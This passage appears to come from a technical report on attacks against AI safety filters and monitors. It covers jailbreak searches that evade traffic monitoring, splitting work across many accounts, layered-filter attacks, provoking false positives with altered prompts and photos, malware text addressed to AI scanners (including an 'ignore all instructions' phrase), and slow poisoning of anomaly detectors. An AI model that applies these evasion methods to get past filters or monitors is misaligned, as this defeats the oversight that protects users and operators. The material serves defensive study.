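The finished jailbreak is hard to recognise in a single exchange, because the search has selected it for looking harmless to the filter. But the search itself sets off a relatively large number of flags, according to the abstract of *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*. At Anthropic's refusal rate of 0.05%, 660,000 ordinary requests would produce about 330 flags. If the filter blocked even a tenth of the search's 660,000 queries, there would be 66,000. AISI therefore recommends traffic-level monitoring, and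 says a normal account would probably have lost access after repeated flags. It also reports that both companies have since developed mitigations against this attack.

### The limits of monitoring many requests

Traffic-level monitoring needs something to add up. One standard method keeps a running total of suspicion:

new total = max(0, old total + score of the latest message − allowance)

It raises an alarm when the total passes a limit. With an allowance of 0.3 and a limit of 1, a run of messages scoring 0.5 each sets off the alarm at the sixth message, while a run scoring 0.2 each never sets it off.

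Attackers can exploit this by splitting a harmful task into polite, innocuous steps. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) describes a trial of such a monitor on 6,000 conversations, of which 2,526 ended in a successful jailbreak. The monitor caught 12% of the successful jailbreaks and flagged 15% of the other conversations. Only about 37% of its alarms were therefore correct, slightly worse than picking conversations at random, since 42% of them contained a jailbreak. The calculation worked as designed, but the individual messages contained nothing for it to add up. AISI's search is much easier to monitor because every block leaves a record.

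An attacker can also spread the work over many accounts. The best-documented campaigns try to copy a model by collecting its answers in bulk. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) discusses two that Anthropic reported. One ran more than 151 million exchanges through over 3,500 accounts in three months, or several hundred per account per day, and Anthropic linked the accounts because they all used the same fixed prompt. The other passed on almost 300,000 requests from real customers through 5,380 accounts in ten days, or about six per account per day. If relayed requests follow the same statistical pattern as those of ordinary users, it is mathematically impossible for a monitor that sees only the queries to separate them, however good its classifier is.

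The same research suggests a more active approach, where the provider slows randomly chosen accounts and checks whether their work moves elsewhere. In simulations, this caught every campaign that reassigned the delayed work. A search for a jailbreak should be easier to spot than a relay, since ordinary customers do not produce thousands of blocked prompts. But the provider must first connect the accounts, and it needs stored records to do that.

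### How layers of filters fail

If three independent filter layers each let through one attempt in 100, only one attempt in a million gets past all three. Developers often use this calculation to justify layered filters. But an attacker who can tell which layer stopped an attempt can work on one layer at a time, and about 300 attempts may then be enough.

In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) at the research organisation FAR.AI built a system to test this that others could inspect. They put an input filter and an output filter around Qwen3-14B, a freely downloadable model. Their best filter was Google's general-purpose model Gemma 2, given instructions and a few examples. It did better than ShieldGemma, which Google had made from Gemma 2 specifically for safety filtering.

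Three standard attacks never succeeded against this system on a set of clearly harmful questions. An attack designed for layered filters succeeded on 71% of those questions when the researchers could see which layer had blocked each attempt. That figure is for the best of four versions, so a typical attempt would do worse. The conditions otherwise favoured the defence, because the filters were so strict that they refused 15% of harmless questions, far more than most businesses would accept.

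The researchers also prepared an attack on a stand-in system and then used it on the real target, where it succeeded on 33% of the questions. The attacker uses the stand-in for the work that would raise many flags and needs only about 40 attempts per question on the target, so traffic-level monitoring may have few flags to detect. However, the output filters in the study read only finished answers, and McKenzie and colleagues expect the stand-in attack to fail against filters that, like Anthropic's, score an answer as the model writes it. They also report finding weaknesses in the protections of Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 by attacking one component at a time.

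Their recommendations are mostly about giving attackers less information. A refusal should look the same whichever part of the system produced it. A blocked request should still pass through the remaining stages, so that the response time does not reveal where it was blocked. Developers should not release their filters, or closely related models, as open models or public moderation services. They can also make an attacker's stand-in for the filter less useful by training the filter on private data or starting from a model that nobody outside the company has.

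Some of this conflicts with what customers need. Fable 5 notifies users whenever a filter diverts their request to another model. That notice is useful to a programmer whose harmless request went to a weaker model, but it is also useful to an attacker. A developer can hardly keep diversions secret when a filter produces many false positives, so a low false positive rate is valuable for security as well as convenience.

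### Bug bounties for filters

A bug bounty pays outsiders to report weaknesses. In ordinary software, a report usually identifies a specific fault that programmers can repair. A jailbreak report is more like one sample from an unknown number of similar attacks, so patching that one prompt may achieve little. Anthropic gets more from the reports by reusing them. Cunningham and colleagues compared their probes and classifiers on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from human testers, excluding testers whose attempts were in the training data.

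The number of hours testers spend without a success is some evidence of a filter's strength, but it depends on who took part. Participants in the bounty found no jailbreak that got the two-stage system in the table above to answer all eight questions in detail. Experts outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for that system, using automated tools and substantial effort. AISI's program also succeeded where most human entrants had failed.

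Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that external bounty testers spent more than 1,000 hours on Fable 5's cybersecurity filters before launch without finding a universal jailbreak. By the same calculation as before, this result is compatible with one success per 333 hours. In the same announcement, Anthropic disclosed that AISI had already made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first round of testing. After the events of June 2026, Anthropic opened a new HackerOne bounty programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 and said it was forming a team to monitor the most important reporting channels around the clock.

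### The US directive of June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, together with Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards for a small group of approved users. Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including those who worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone.

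The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on a Friday and gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed that the Commerce Department sent the letter.

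On 30 June Anthropic gave a fuller account, saying that Amazon researchers had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic reported that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration of the exploit.

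This account comes from a company with an interest in making the finding look minor, and its description of the finding became somewhat more serious over time. The 12 June statement described a request to read some code and fix its flaws, but did not mention the code for exploiting one of them. The later account calls the whole episode routine defensive work. However, the filter rules Anthropic published after restoring access place exploit development in a high-risk category that Fable 5's filters should block. The filters may have missed something they were built to catch, even if the result gave attackers nothing new.

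Anthropic objected to the order, arguing that every company's safeguards have narrow jailbreaks, so the same standard would stop almost all new releases. The best argument for acting quickly is that nobody can know in the first days whether a narrow jailbreak will widen. Neither argument shows how serious a jailbreak must be before a government steps in, and the industry had no agreed scale for rating severity.

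The government allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day with the additional classifier that blocked Amazon's technique. Researchers from the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, considered both extraordinarily strong. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards.

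It then drafted a severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical) and adds up four judgements:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available
- how many different tasks it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily others could find it

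A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools is rated 0, whatever the other answers are. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding would probably rate 0. The rating can also change while the model stays the same. In one of Anthropic's examples, a jailbreak that found the Log4Shell flaw would have been serious in December 2021 but would rate 0 now that every scanner detects the flaw. The rating is a sensible measure of danger but a poor measure of a filter, because a filter can fail badly on a request that is harmless today. The rating also depends on who judges what other tools can do, and in June 2026 the published comparison came from the developer itself.

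### What the system cards report

Fable 5's system card, the developer's document on the model's tests and safeguards, describes cybersecurity filters with the same general design as the system in Cunningham and colleagues' paper, according to SC Media. One stage screens the model's internal activations, and a classifier then checks what it flags. The training data included forbidden cybersecurity exchanges and attacks from automated testers.

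The filters now cover much more than weapons. At launch, Anthropic reported that Fable 5's filters for cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model intervened in less than 5% of sessions on average. The weapons filter of January 2026 refused 0.05% of requests. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the first is an upper limit and a session can contain many requests. Still, a wider range of subjects and a deliberate safety margin would tend to raise the rate.

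Fable 5.1 followed later in 2026. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that its cybersecurity filtering had 60% fewer false positives and, for users of Anthropic's coding tool, about 60% fewer interventions per session. These are different measures, because interventions include correct blocks. Part of the drop also comes from a rule change, since Anthropic now lets the model look for software vulnerabilities, though not write exploits for them. A filter that allows more will intervene less often even if it is no better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

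The system card for Fable 5.1 states that Anthropic has found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. Two outside organisations tested the cybersecurity filters, and the security company Gray Swan ran automated attacks on them. "Critical" is the highest level on Anthropic's draft scale, so the statement does not rule out that testers found less severe jailbreaks.

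## Harmless requests made to look dangerous

Attackers can also make a filter block harmless requests, so that customers lose the service. If people review what the filter flags, the false alarms make real cases harder to find. Angry customers and a growing backlog give the operator a strong reason to raise the threshold for flagging requests. An attacker can therefore cause false alarms to pressure the operator into letting more harmful requests through.

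In the toy classifier described earlier, a harmless request with the embedding (0.8, 0.7) has a total of −0.1, so moving the embedding by less than 0.05 in the right direction makes the filter block the request. The certified filter that checks 21 versions of each prompt is even easier to set off.

### Blocking a user's text requests

Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024), in *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, tried this on text. Their attacker adds a short string to the template that a user's software wraps around every prompt. With full access to the weights of Meta's Llama Guard 3, they made it block more than 97% of harmless requests by adding about 30 innocent-looking characters. Across seven versions of the test, the attack succeeded an average of 76% of the time against the first Llama Guard and 93% against the third. They conclude that developers had paid little attention to filters wrongly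 blocking harmless requests.

The attack was much less effective against OpenAI's GPT-4o, whose weights are secret. It made the model refuse at most 16% of requests, and strings prepared on Llama Guard 3 worked less than 1% of the time. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because GPT-4o reasons more before it answers, but they did not test this. GPT-4o is also a different kind of target, a general model trained to refuse requests itself.

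To use this attack, someone must break into the user's software or trick the user into installing a malicious template. An intruder with that much access could usually do something worse, but this attack is attractive because the victim sees only a service that keeps refusing, and may blame the provider. Zhang and colleagues tested two published defences, which reduced the attack's success but left the filter catching fewer than 30% of harmful prompts and flagging more than 10% of harmless ones.

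### Altered photos against four guard models

An attacker can use pictures to get harmless requests blocked without breaking into any system. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who posts altered photos of everyday scenes online and waits for other people to use them. The alteration gives a harmless photo an embedding close to those of forbidden pictures, so when someone uploads the photo to an image editor or a chatbot, the guard model blocks the request.

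The tests covered four open guard models that read a picture together with a prompt, and the attacker had full access to each model's weights. The table shows the percentage of harmless photos that each guard blocked when they were paired with realistic user requests. The ranges cover two sets of up to 100 photos. The smaller alteration could change each colour value by up to 8 steps out of 255, and the larger one by up to 16.

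| Guard model | Smaller alteration | Larger alteration |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 78–81 | 83–84 |
| LLaVA-Guard | 74–78 | 79 |
| Qwen-Guard | 78–81 | 83–86 |
| ShieldVLM | 70–73 | 76–77 |

The guards blocked almost none of the original photos, partly because the researchers had replaced any prompt that caused a false alarm on an unaltered photo.

The attack is hard mainly because the attacker doesn't know what users will ask. Llama Guard 3 Vision blocked 97% of photos altered with an older method when users sent the prompts the attacker had prepared for, but only 69% when they sent new, realistic ones. With the new method, the rates were 99% and 83%. The claim that people cannot see the alterations is based on example pictures and an automatic similarity score.

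Photos prepared for one guard worked on another only 0.7% to 3.7% of the time. Shi and colleagues point out that a company could therefore disrupt a competitor's filter without affecting its own. For the same reason, a company with a private filter is at little risk from this version of the attack. Shi and colleagues did not test any commercial moderation service.

Three simple defences made the attack on Llama Guard 3 Vision less successful. Compressing the photos cut the success rate from 78% to 71%, blurring them cut it to 67%, and smoothing them cut it to 61%. The photos had not been prepared to survive such processing, so an attacker who expected it would probably do better.

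### Commercial image editors

To protect people's portraits from manipulation by strangers, Nasery, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *MIRAGE*, altered harmless photos so that commercial AI image editors would refuse to edit them. OpenAI's editor refused nearly all of the 148 test photos, and Google's and xAI's refused close to 90%. The editors accepted most photos altered by older methods, so they were not simply refusing everything.

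The researchers had no access to the companies' filters. They aimed each alteration at a group of open models, whereas Shi and colleagues prepared each photo for a single guard. That difference probably explains why only the researchers' alterations carried over to unknown filters. Keeping a filter private is therefore weaker protection than the figures from *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* suggest. The same altered photo would get an honest customer's request blocked as readily as a malicious stranger's.

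Ordinary image processing did little to help. Screenshots and compression made no difference, and OpenAI's editor still refused 72% of the photos after the most effective crop. Reversing the alteration with open models worked far better, cutting refusals by Google's and xAI's editors to 12.5%, but it degraded the pictures. An operator who did this to every upload would spoil customers' photos and probably make forbidden pictures look more innocent too.

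Nasery and colleagues argue that companies have a legal incentive to tolerate false positives, which makes the attack easier. Their results date from 10 June 2026, and providers can change their filters without notice.

### A review team that can handle 1,500 cases

In this invented example, a service receives 100,000 harmless requests and 100 harmful ones a day. Its filter flags 1% of the harmless requests and 95 of the harmful ones, and blocks each flagged request until a reviewer has looked at it. The reviewers can handle 1,500 cases a day, so they have time to spare. Then an attacker makes another 2% of the harmless requests look dangerous.

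| | Before the attack | Attack, same threshold | Attack, higher threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary false alarms | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50 |
| Altered harmless requests flagged | 0 | 2,000 | 1,200 |
| Harmful requests flagged | 95 | 95 | 55 |
| **Cases to review** | **1,095** | **3,095** | **1,305** |
| Harmful requests missed | 5 | 5 | 45 |

If the operator leaves the threshold unchanged, the backlog grows by 1,595 cases a day. Reviewers who pick cases at random see only about 46 of the 95 harmful requests, and about 1,550 harmless ones are still blocked at the end of the day. The attack also lowers the share of harmful cases from one in 12 to one in 33, and reviewers who so rarely find anything wrong are likely to look less carefully.

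Raising the threshold brings the workload back under 1,500, but the filter then misses nine times as many harmful requests. The operator has to raise the threshold a long way because the attacker designed the altered requests to score high. Ordinary false alarms, many of which score near the old threshold, disappear first.

A much smaller attack could still cause trouble, because the team has room for only 405 more cases a day. At a success rate of 80%, roughly what Shi and colleagues measured, about 500 uploads of altered photos would use up that capacity. Shi and colleagues did not test whether an attacker could get that many honest users to upload the photos.

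The assumed 1% is lower than the rate measured in one study. *HE-Guardrail* (2026) reports that Llama Guard rejected 33 of 1,805 harmless prompts, or 1.8%. More than half of those prompts came from a collection designed to provoke unnecessary refusals, but the rate on the ordinary ones was still 1.4%. At 1.8%, the imaginary team would exceed its limit even without an attacker.

### Remedies and their price

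The operator could require a second filter to agree before blocking a request. Suppose the second filter clears 80% of the ordinary false alarms and misses 5% of the harmful requests. If it also flags 3.7% of the altered requests, the highest transfer rate Shi and colleagues found, the reviewers get about 360 cases a day. Together the two filters miss about 10 harmful requests, compared with 45 with the higher threshold. But if the attacker has targeted many models at once and the second filter also flags 88% of the altered requests, about 2,050 cases remain and the team is still overwhelmed. Requiring agreement also makes evasion easier, since a harmful request now needs to get past only one of the two filters.

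Attackers can also exploit the time a guard model takes to check an AI agent's actions. *From Shield to Target* (2026) describes attacks that keep the guard model busy for so long that the agent stalls. When the researchers had the system block any action whose check took longer than 30 seconds, it blocked 34 of 55 actions, and the agent finished three of its ten tasks instead of five. If the system instead allowed actions after the time limit, attackers could use the delay to get past the guard.

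Rate limits by source work against an attacker who sends the requests. They do little when thousands of honest users each upload one altered photo, and against Zhang and colleagues' attack they would restrict the victim, whose account produces all the blocked requests. Counting blocks by picture makes more sense. If reviewers clear a photo once, the operator can stop flagging copies of it. The clearance should cover only the picture, or people could attach a cleared picture to a harmful prompt. Even then, an attacker can always post more pictures.

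Telling users why the filter blocked them lets honest people correct a misunderstanding. But in 77% to 81% of cases, Shi and colleagues also got the guard to give a false reason of their choosing, assigning a harmless photo to a category such as violent or sex-related crime. A customer accused of such a crime after uploading a picture of a van may be more upset than one given no explanation. Detailed reasons also help attackers, as Fable 5's notices do. Telling users only whether the picture or the text caused the block would avoid the accusation and still give honest users something to act on.

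An appeal route limits review to the cases that users care enough about to appeal. If 30% of the 3,000 harmless users in the example appealed, the reviewers would have 900 cases and could finish them the same day. The other 2,100 users would go without the service or move to a competitor. Some people with harmful requests would also appeal with a plausible story, and an attacker with many accounts could flood the appeals queue. A sudden rise in successful appeals would at least warn the operator that something is wrong. Zhang and colleagues similarly advise users to have the whole path from their software to the filter inspected by hand if many requests fail.

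### Cases outside research

Attackers have already tried to set off safety filters to stop AI tools from examining malware. *GuardBreaker* (2026), by the security company ESET, describes a script that the Russia-aligned group UAC-0099 used against a target in Ukraine. The group had put a decoy request for help with a weapon in a comment, which has no effect when the script runs. ESET believes the aim was to trigger a refusal from an AI scanner before it reached the malicious code. The comment shows that the group expected such a scanner, but it doesn't show whether the trick worked.

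In June 2026 the security company Socket found similar text at the start of malicious code in Python packages, SC Media reported. Socket's researchers called it a practical trick against systems that rely first on a language model, but said conventional detection still worked.

The trick is unreliable. *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026), a study for the security group Cisco Talos, examined 84 malware samples collected between January 2025 and July 2026. All contained text addressed to AI tools, though some of it tried to persuade the tool that the file was safe rather than provoke a refusal. The best techniques influenced the result in the attacker's favour in about 35% of test runs. The text also has to be readable to work, so defenders can search for it and treat it as a sign of malware.

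Fetterman recommends building analysis tools that treat text inside a file as evidence and never as an instruction. This helps against instructions embedded in the file. It may not help if the tool runs on a commercial model whose provider filters all input, because that filter can flag a forbidden subject wherever it appears.

These cases all involve malware. The publicly known incidents do not include one in which somebody spread altered photos to get ordinary customers blocked.

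False positives can hurt defenders even when nobody triggers them deliberately. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its staff first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but the providers' filters blocked requests containing the attacker's commands. Fortune (2026) identified the commercial models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on their own machines, which also kept the stolen passwords and other sensitive data in-house.

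Cisco Talos' *The Safety Penalty* argues from this case that security teams should measure how often their models refuse and keep a less restricted model in reserve. Cisco sells security products, but measuring refusals is still good advice. The paper also proposes a gateway that automatically sends refused requests to a smaller model under the team's own control. The team would get an answer every time, but would have to maintain two systems that may read the same file differently. An attacker who can provoke a refusal could also choose which model reads the malware, and the smaller one may be easier to fool. Sending refused requests to a person avoids that problem, but Cisco Talos notes that the wait can give an intruder time to finish.

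## Slow poisoning of a network anomaly detector

Poisoning tampers with the data a filter learns from, whereas the attacks described so far fool a finished filter. One of the best-studied early targets was an anomaly detector, a system that learns what normal activity looks like and flags departures from it. *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008) showed that an attacker could train a network's detector to overlook a later attack by adding a modest amount of traffic to the network.

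Anomaly detectors are exposed to slow poisoning because nobody labels their training data. Unlike a spam filter, which learns from messages that people have marked as spam or legitimate, an anomaly detector treats nearly all recent activity as normal, so anyone who can produce some of that activity can influence what it learns.

### How the detector defines normal traffic

The detector monitors a backbone network, the long-distance links that join smaller networks. It is meant to detect denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with traffic until it stops working. The operator can measure the total traffic on each link but cannot directly measure how much travels on each route between two cities. A flood on one route can go unnoticed because the link totals are already large.

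Traffic on different links tends to rise and fall together, since the same daily and weekly routines drive it. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the few patterns that account for most of this shared variation. On Abilene, a US research network with 12 sites, four patterns were enough to describe most of the variation across 54 link measurements. The detector subtracts the average from each new set of measurements x and works out how much of the difference the patterns explain. The rest is the residual:

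residual = (x − average) − (the part of x − average that the patterns explain)

If the squared length of the residual is above a threshold, the detector raises an alarm.

In an invented network with two links whose traffic always rises and falls equally, the only pattern is (1, 1). A surge of 10 units on the first link alone is the point (10, 0). The closest multiple of the pattern is (5, 5), which leaves a residual of (5, −5) with a squared length of 50. This exceeds the detector's threshold of 30, so it raises an alarm. If retraining turns the pattern to (2, 1), the detector treats it as normal for traffic on the first link to move twice as much as on the second. The closest point to the same surge is then (8, 4), and the residual is (2, −4). Its squared length is 20, which is below the threshold, so the detector raises no alarm.

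PCA chooses the directions in which the data varies most, and it measures variation by squared distance from the average. A measurement 10 units from the average therefore counts 100 times as much as one that is 1 unit away, so a few extreme measurements can turn the chosen directions towards themselves.

### Why retraining lets normal drift

Network traffic changes over the months, so operators retrain the detector regularly. In their studies, Rubinstein and colleagues retrained it every week on the previous week's traffic. In the longer tests, the system threw out traffic from any period the detector had flagged before each retraining.

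That precaution depends on the detector it is supposed to protect. Slightly unusual traffic raises no alarm, so it stays in the training data and makes slightly more unusual traffic look normal the following week. Each version of the detector filters the training data for the next, and nothing keeps later versions close to the original definition of normal. Rubinstein and colleagues call the gradual form of the attack "Boiling Frog", after the folk tale about a frog that fails to notice slowly warming water.

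### How much extra traffic it took

The attacker in the main test could see the traffic at one entry point and add more there, but could not delay or delete anyone else's. On clean data, the detector missed 4% of simulated floods. Adding an average of 4% more traffic to the affected links doubled that rate, and adding 10% raised it to 24%.

*Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (Nelson, 2010) gives slightly different figures from later work on the same problem. The detector missed 3.67% of floods before the attack and 28% after the attacker increased traffic by 10%. A hypothetical attacker who knew all present and future traffic, and could add to any link, raised the miss rate to 38% with the same increase. That attacker could raise it above 90% with about 30% extra traffic, but Nelson points out that the operator would probably notice such a large increase.

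The poisoning also worsened the detector's trade-off between missed attacks and false alarms. With 20% extra traffic, the detector was close to guessing at random, so the operator could not have fixed it by moving the threshold. Rubinstein and colleagues reported that giving the detector more patterns did not protect it either.

These results come from tests that favoured the detector. Nelson used two consecutive weeks of August 2004 in which it had missed the fewest attacks, training it on one and testing it on the other. The test placed a simulated flood on each of the 144 routes in each of the week's 2,016 five-minute periods, about 290,000 in all. All the floods were the same size, which makes it easy to compare results before and after poisoning but is unrealistic, since a flood that stands out on a quiet route may be small for a busy one.

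In the slow version, traffic on the affected links grew by 5% a week for three weeks, and the detector then missed about half the floods. When traffic grew by 15% a week, it missed more than 70% after three weeks. The detector discarded only about 5% of the added traffic at the slower growth rates. At 15% it discarded more in the first weeks, but after about a month it had learned enough of the poisoned traffic that the share it discarded also fell to about 5%.

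Adding traffic gradually saved the attacker less traffic than the weekly figure suggests. Three successive weekly increases of 5% compound to about 16%, while an attacker who added all the traffic in one week needed roughly 18% to make the detector miss half the floods. The main advantage of the gradual attack is that traffic changes little from one week to the next. *Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors*, a short account of the same line of research, emphasises the saving in traffic and describes the extra time as moderate.

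A more serious reservation about the three-week result is that it comes from artificial traffic. Nelson tried to use the six months of real Abilene data, but PCA often performed badly from one week to the next even without an attacker. The researchers therefore generated traffic with realistic daily and weekly cycles that stayed the same over time. Nelson argues that a detector that fails under such easy conditions would also fail under harder ones. That is plausible, but the researchers did not measure how well slow poisoning would work on a real network whose traffic was changing for other reasons. Ringberg, Soule and colleagues had already found, in *Sensitivity of PCA for Traffic Anomaly Detection*, that this kind of detector was difficult to tune on two real backbone networks, so some of its weakness had nothing to do with poisoning.

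### ANTIDOTE

*Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) proposed a replacement detector that limits the influence of extreme measurements. It draws on robust statistics, the study of estimates that stay stable when part of the data is wrong.

The idea is easiest to see with five numbers: 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12. Their average is 10 and their standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is about 1.6. If someone changes the 12 to 60, the average jumps to 19.6 and the standard deviation to 22.6. The median, the middle value, is still 10. ANTIDOTE measures spread with the median absolute deviation, or MAD:

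MAD = median of |each value − the median of all values|

For the original numbers, the distances from the median are 2, 1, 0, 1 and 2, so the MAD is 1. After the change they are 2, 1, 0, 1 and 50, and the MAD is still 1. An attacker would have to control half the values to push the MAD as far as they liked. With a smaller share, they could still move it, but only by a limited amount.

ANTIDOTE looks for the patterns along which traffic has the largest MAD, whereas PCA looks for those with the largest variance. It also measures deviations from a version of the median that works for many links at once. No fast exact method exists for finding these patterns, so ANTIDOTE uses an approximate search called PCA-GRID, which the statistician Christophe Croux and colleagues published in 2007. The search tries directions at regular angles, keeps the best one and repeats with narrower angles around it.

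The threshold needed changing as well. The original rule assumed that residuals follow a normal distribution, the bell curve, but large residuals were more common than a bell curve allows. With the new patterns, the old rule set the threshold so low that it would have flagged far too much ordinary traffic. ANTIDOTE uses a Laplace distribution, which leaves more room for large values:

threshold = c + b × k

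Here c is the median of the squared residuals, b is a measure of their spread calculated from the MAD, and k is a constant that depends only on the false alarm rate the operator will accept. Because c and b both come from medians, a few huge residuals in the training data cannot raise the threshold much. With the old rule, an attacker who failed to turn the patterns might still have gained by raising the threshold.

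On clean data, ANTIDOTE performed almost as well as PCA. After one week of poisoning, it missed about half as many floods as PCA for the same amount of extra traffic. With 5% extra traffic, it was already the better detector. At 10%, it did better on most of the 144 routes, and on the few where PCA did better, both were nearly perfect.

ANTIDOTE held up best against slow poisoning. When traffic grew by 2% a week, PCA missed more than half the floods after ten weeks, while ANTIDOTE missed fewer than 20%. Faster growth of 5% or 15% a week worked for a few weeks but then became less effective, because ANTIDOTE flagged more and more of the added traffic as abnormal and excluded it from the next round of training. PCA, by contrast, became less able to reject the added traffic as the attack went on.

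This evidence is limited because the attacks were designed for PCA. The attacker who knew everything about the network did best against PCA and worst against ANTIDOTE, which suggests that the attack was poorly suited to ANTIDOTE. Nelson thinks ANTIDOTE is unlikely to fail completely, given the mathematics behind it, but leaves open how much damage an attack built for it could do. The results may therefore be too encouraging, as with the prompt-injection detectors that failed adaptive tests.

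The false alarm figures are probably too favourable as well. Real traffic may contain unrecorded attacks, so the researchers counted only moments close to each route's usual trend as harmless. This excludes the unusual but innocent surges most likely to set off a false alarm. The omission affects both detectors, but it makes ANTIDOTE's slightly worse performance on clean data harder to judge.

Part of that drawback may appear only when a network's traffic changes for legitimate reasons. Suppose a university starts a nightly backup that lasts two hours. The backup takes up about 8% of the week, too little to shift a median much. PCA would soon treat it as normal, but ANTIDOTE might keep flagging it. A method that resists a minority of unusual measurements cannot distinguish those caused by an attacker from those caused by a new customer.

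### A limit on the attacker's share

ANTIDOTE's results are experimental, so they cannot rule out a better attack. Kloft and Laskov (2012), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, proved limits for a simpler detector. This detector averages all its training points to find a centre and flags any new point more than a fixed distance, the radius, from that centre. Each point it accepts becomes training data and moves the centre slightly.

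How quickly an attacker can drag the centre depends on how much the detector remembers. If it starts with n training points and never forgets any, i poisoned points can move the centre by at most

ln(1 + i/n) radii

Many practical detectors drop old data to keep up with change. If the detector always keeps the equivalent of n points, the most effective attack moves the centre by

i/n radii

The table shows what this means for n = 1,000, when all the new data comes from the attacker.

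| Distance to move the centre | Poisoned points needed, nothing forgotten | Poisoned points needed, fixed memory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 radius | about 1,700 | 1,000 |
| 3 radii | about 19,100 | 3,000 |
| 5 radii | about 147,400 | 5,000 |

A detector that keeps all its past data soon becomes very hard for an attacker to shift, but for the same reason it barely adapts to legitimate change. A larger fixed memory is a compromise that slows both the attack and the adaptation. Kloft and Laskov also tested a detector that discards the old point most similar to each new one, which should keep its stored data varied. The attack still progressed at a steady rate, and with high-dimensional data it progressed faster than against simple averaging.

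The picture changes if the attacker supplies only a share v of the new data. In the fixed-memory model, the average shift then levels off at

v / (1 − v) radii

however long the attack continues. With 5% of the data, an attacker can move the centre by about 0.05 radii on average, with 20% by 0.25, and with half the data by one full radius.

The centre eventually stops moving because ordinary data keeps pulling it back. An attacker with a 5% share supplies five of every 100 new points. Each can pull the centre forward with a force of at most one radius, because the detector would reject anything farther away, so their total pull is at most five. The other 95 points lie, on average, around the original centre. When the centre has moved by 0.05 radii, each of them pulls it back with a force of about 0.05, for a total of about five. The two pulls then balance, and continuing the attack moves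 the centre no farther.

This calculation assumes that the detector accepts all ordinary data and that ordinary traffic stays the same. If the centre moves far enough for the detector to start rejecting normal points, those points no longer pull the centre back, but the operator sees more false alarms. Kloft and Laskov also analyse a detector that stops learning when its false alarm rate gets too high. They conclude that limiting either the attacker's share or the false alarms makes poisoning much less effective. Their tests on real web traffic and real attacks confirmed the calculated limits.

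Such a limit may be hard to enforce. To cap each source's share of the training data, operators must know which data comes from the same source, and an attacker can use many computers. On the backbone network, every five-minute total also mixed the attacker's traffic with everyone else's, so the operator could not simply count poisoned measurements. A cap there would have to apply to each source's traffic volume before the system adds up the totals.

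### Detectors in industrial plants

Rubinstein and colleagues studied a detector that relied on a few linear patterns. Newer detectors often use neural networks, and researchers have reached different conclusions about how easily an attacker can poison them.

*Can't Boil This Frog* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2020) examined detectors for industrial control systems, the computers that run pumps, valves and other machinery. The detector was an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. It raised an alarm when the reconstruction differed too much from the input, much as the PCA detector does when too much is left over. The attacker knew everything about the detector and could falsify a sensor's readings, but the plant's controller received the same false readings. The detector retrained only on data that had raised no alarm.

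Kravchik and Shabtai poisoned the detector for some attacks of limited size on simple artificial signals. They then tested it on recordings from a small water treatment plant built for research in Singapore. The recordings included attacks that falsified sensor readings to overflow or drain a tank. The detector resisted poisoning for all ten of the attacks that suited the test. They concluded that neural detectors that monitor physical systems are more robust than those used for malware or images.

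A year later, *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2021) reported successful poisoning on both artificial signals and real plant data, using the same two types of attack, and analysed possible protections. The newer result shows that these detectors can sometimes be poisoned. This is consistent with the ten earlier failures, because a detector may resist one false reading and accept another.

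Physical processes seem to hinder the attacker. In *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors*, Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues (2022) added a simulated chemical plant whose controller responds to the false readings. If a sensor reports that a tank is emptying, the controller may open a valve, which changes the readings from other sensors and can make the poisoning easier to notice. Recorded data cannot react to an attack, so tests on it may overstate the danger to a working plant.

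Spare sensors help when a sensor breaks but offer less protection against an attacker. According to the 2021 paper, they usually sit in the same place and come from the same supplier as the originals, so one attacker could reach them all.

### Keeping retraining in check

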